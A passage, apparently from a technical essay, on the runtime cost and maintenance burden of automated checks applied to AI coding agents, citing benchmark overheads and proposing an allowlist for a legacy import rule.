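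Pike's claim about cost holds for some checks. The messages from Chapados and colleagues' program typically made up about 1% or less of the tokens the model processed. Measuring test coverage added more overhead because the program had to rerun the agent's tests after each change, which on SlopCodeBench took a third or more of the time the model needed. Repairs also take time. In *ContextCov*'s benchmark, the average run lasted 422 seconds with the checks and 328 without them. The checks took 28 seconds per task to produce feedback, while the reviewing model took 134.

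Checks also need maintenance. An outdated check can block correct work until someone changes it. Even a current check can get in the way, and one safeguard in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's log of 118 failures stopped a harmless edit. A new check may fail immediately, since existing code in Ghimire and Damian's study already broke 18% of the dependency rules on the day developers wrote them down. The import test above could include a list of the files that already break the rule and fail only when another file does. Developers would remove files from the list as they fixed them, and would know the migration had stalled if the list stopped shrinking.
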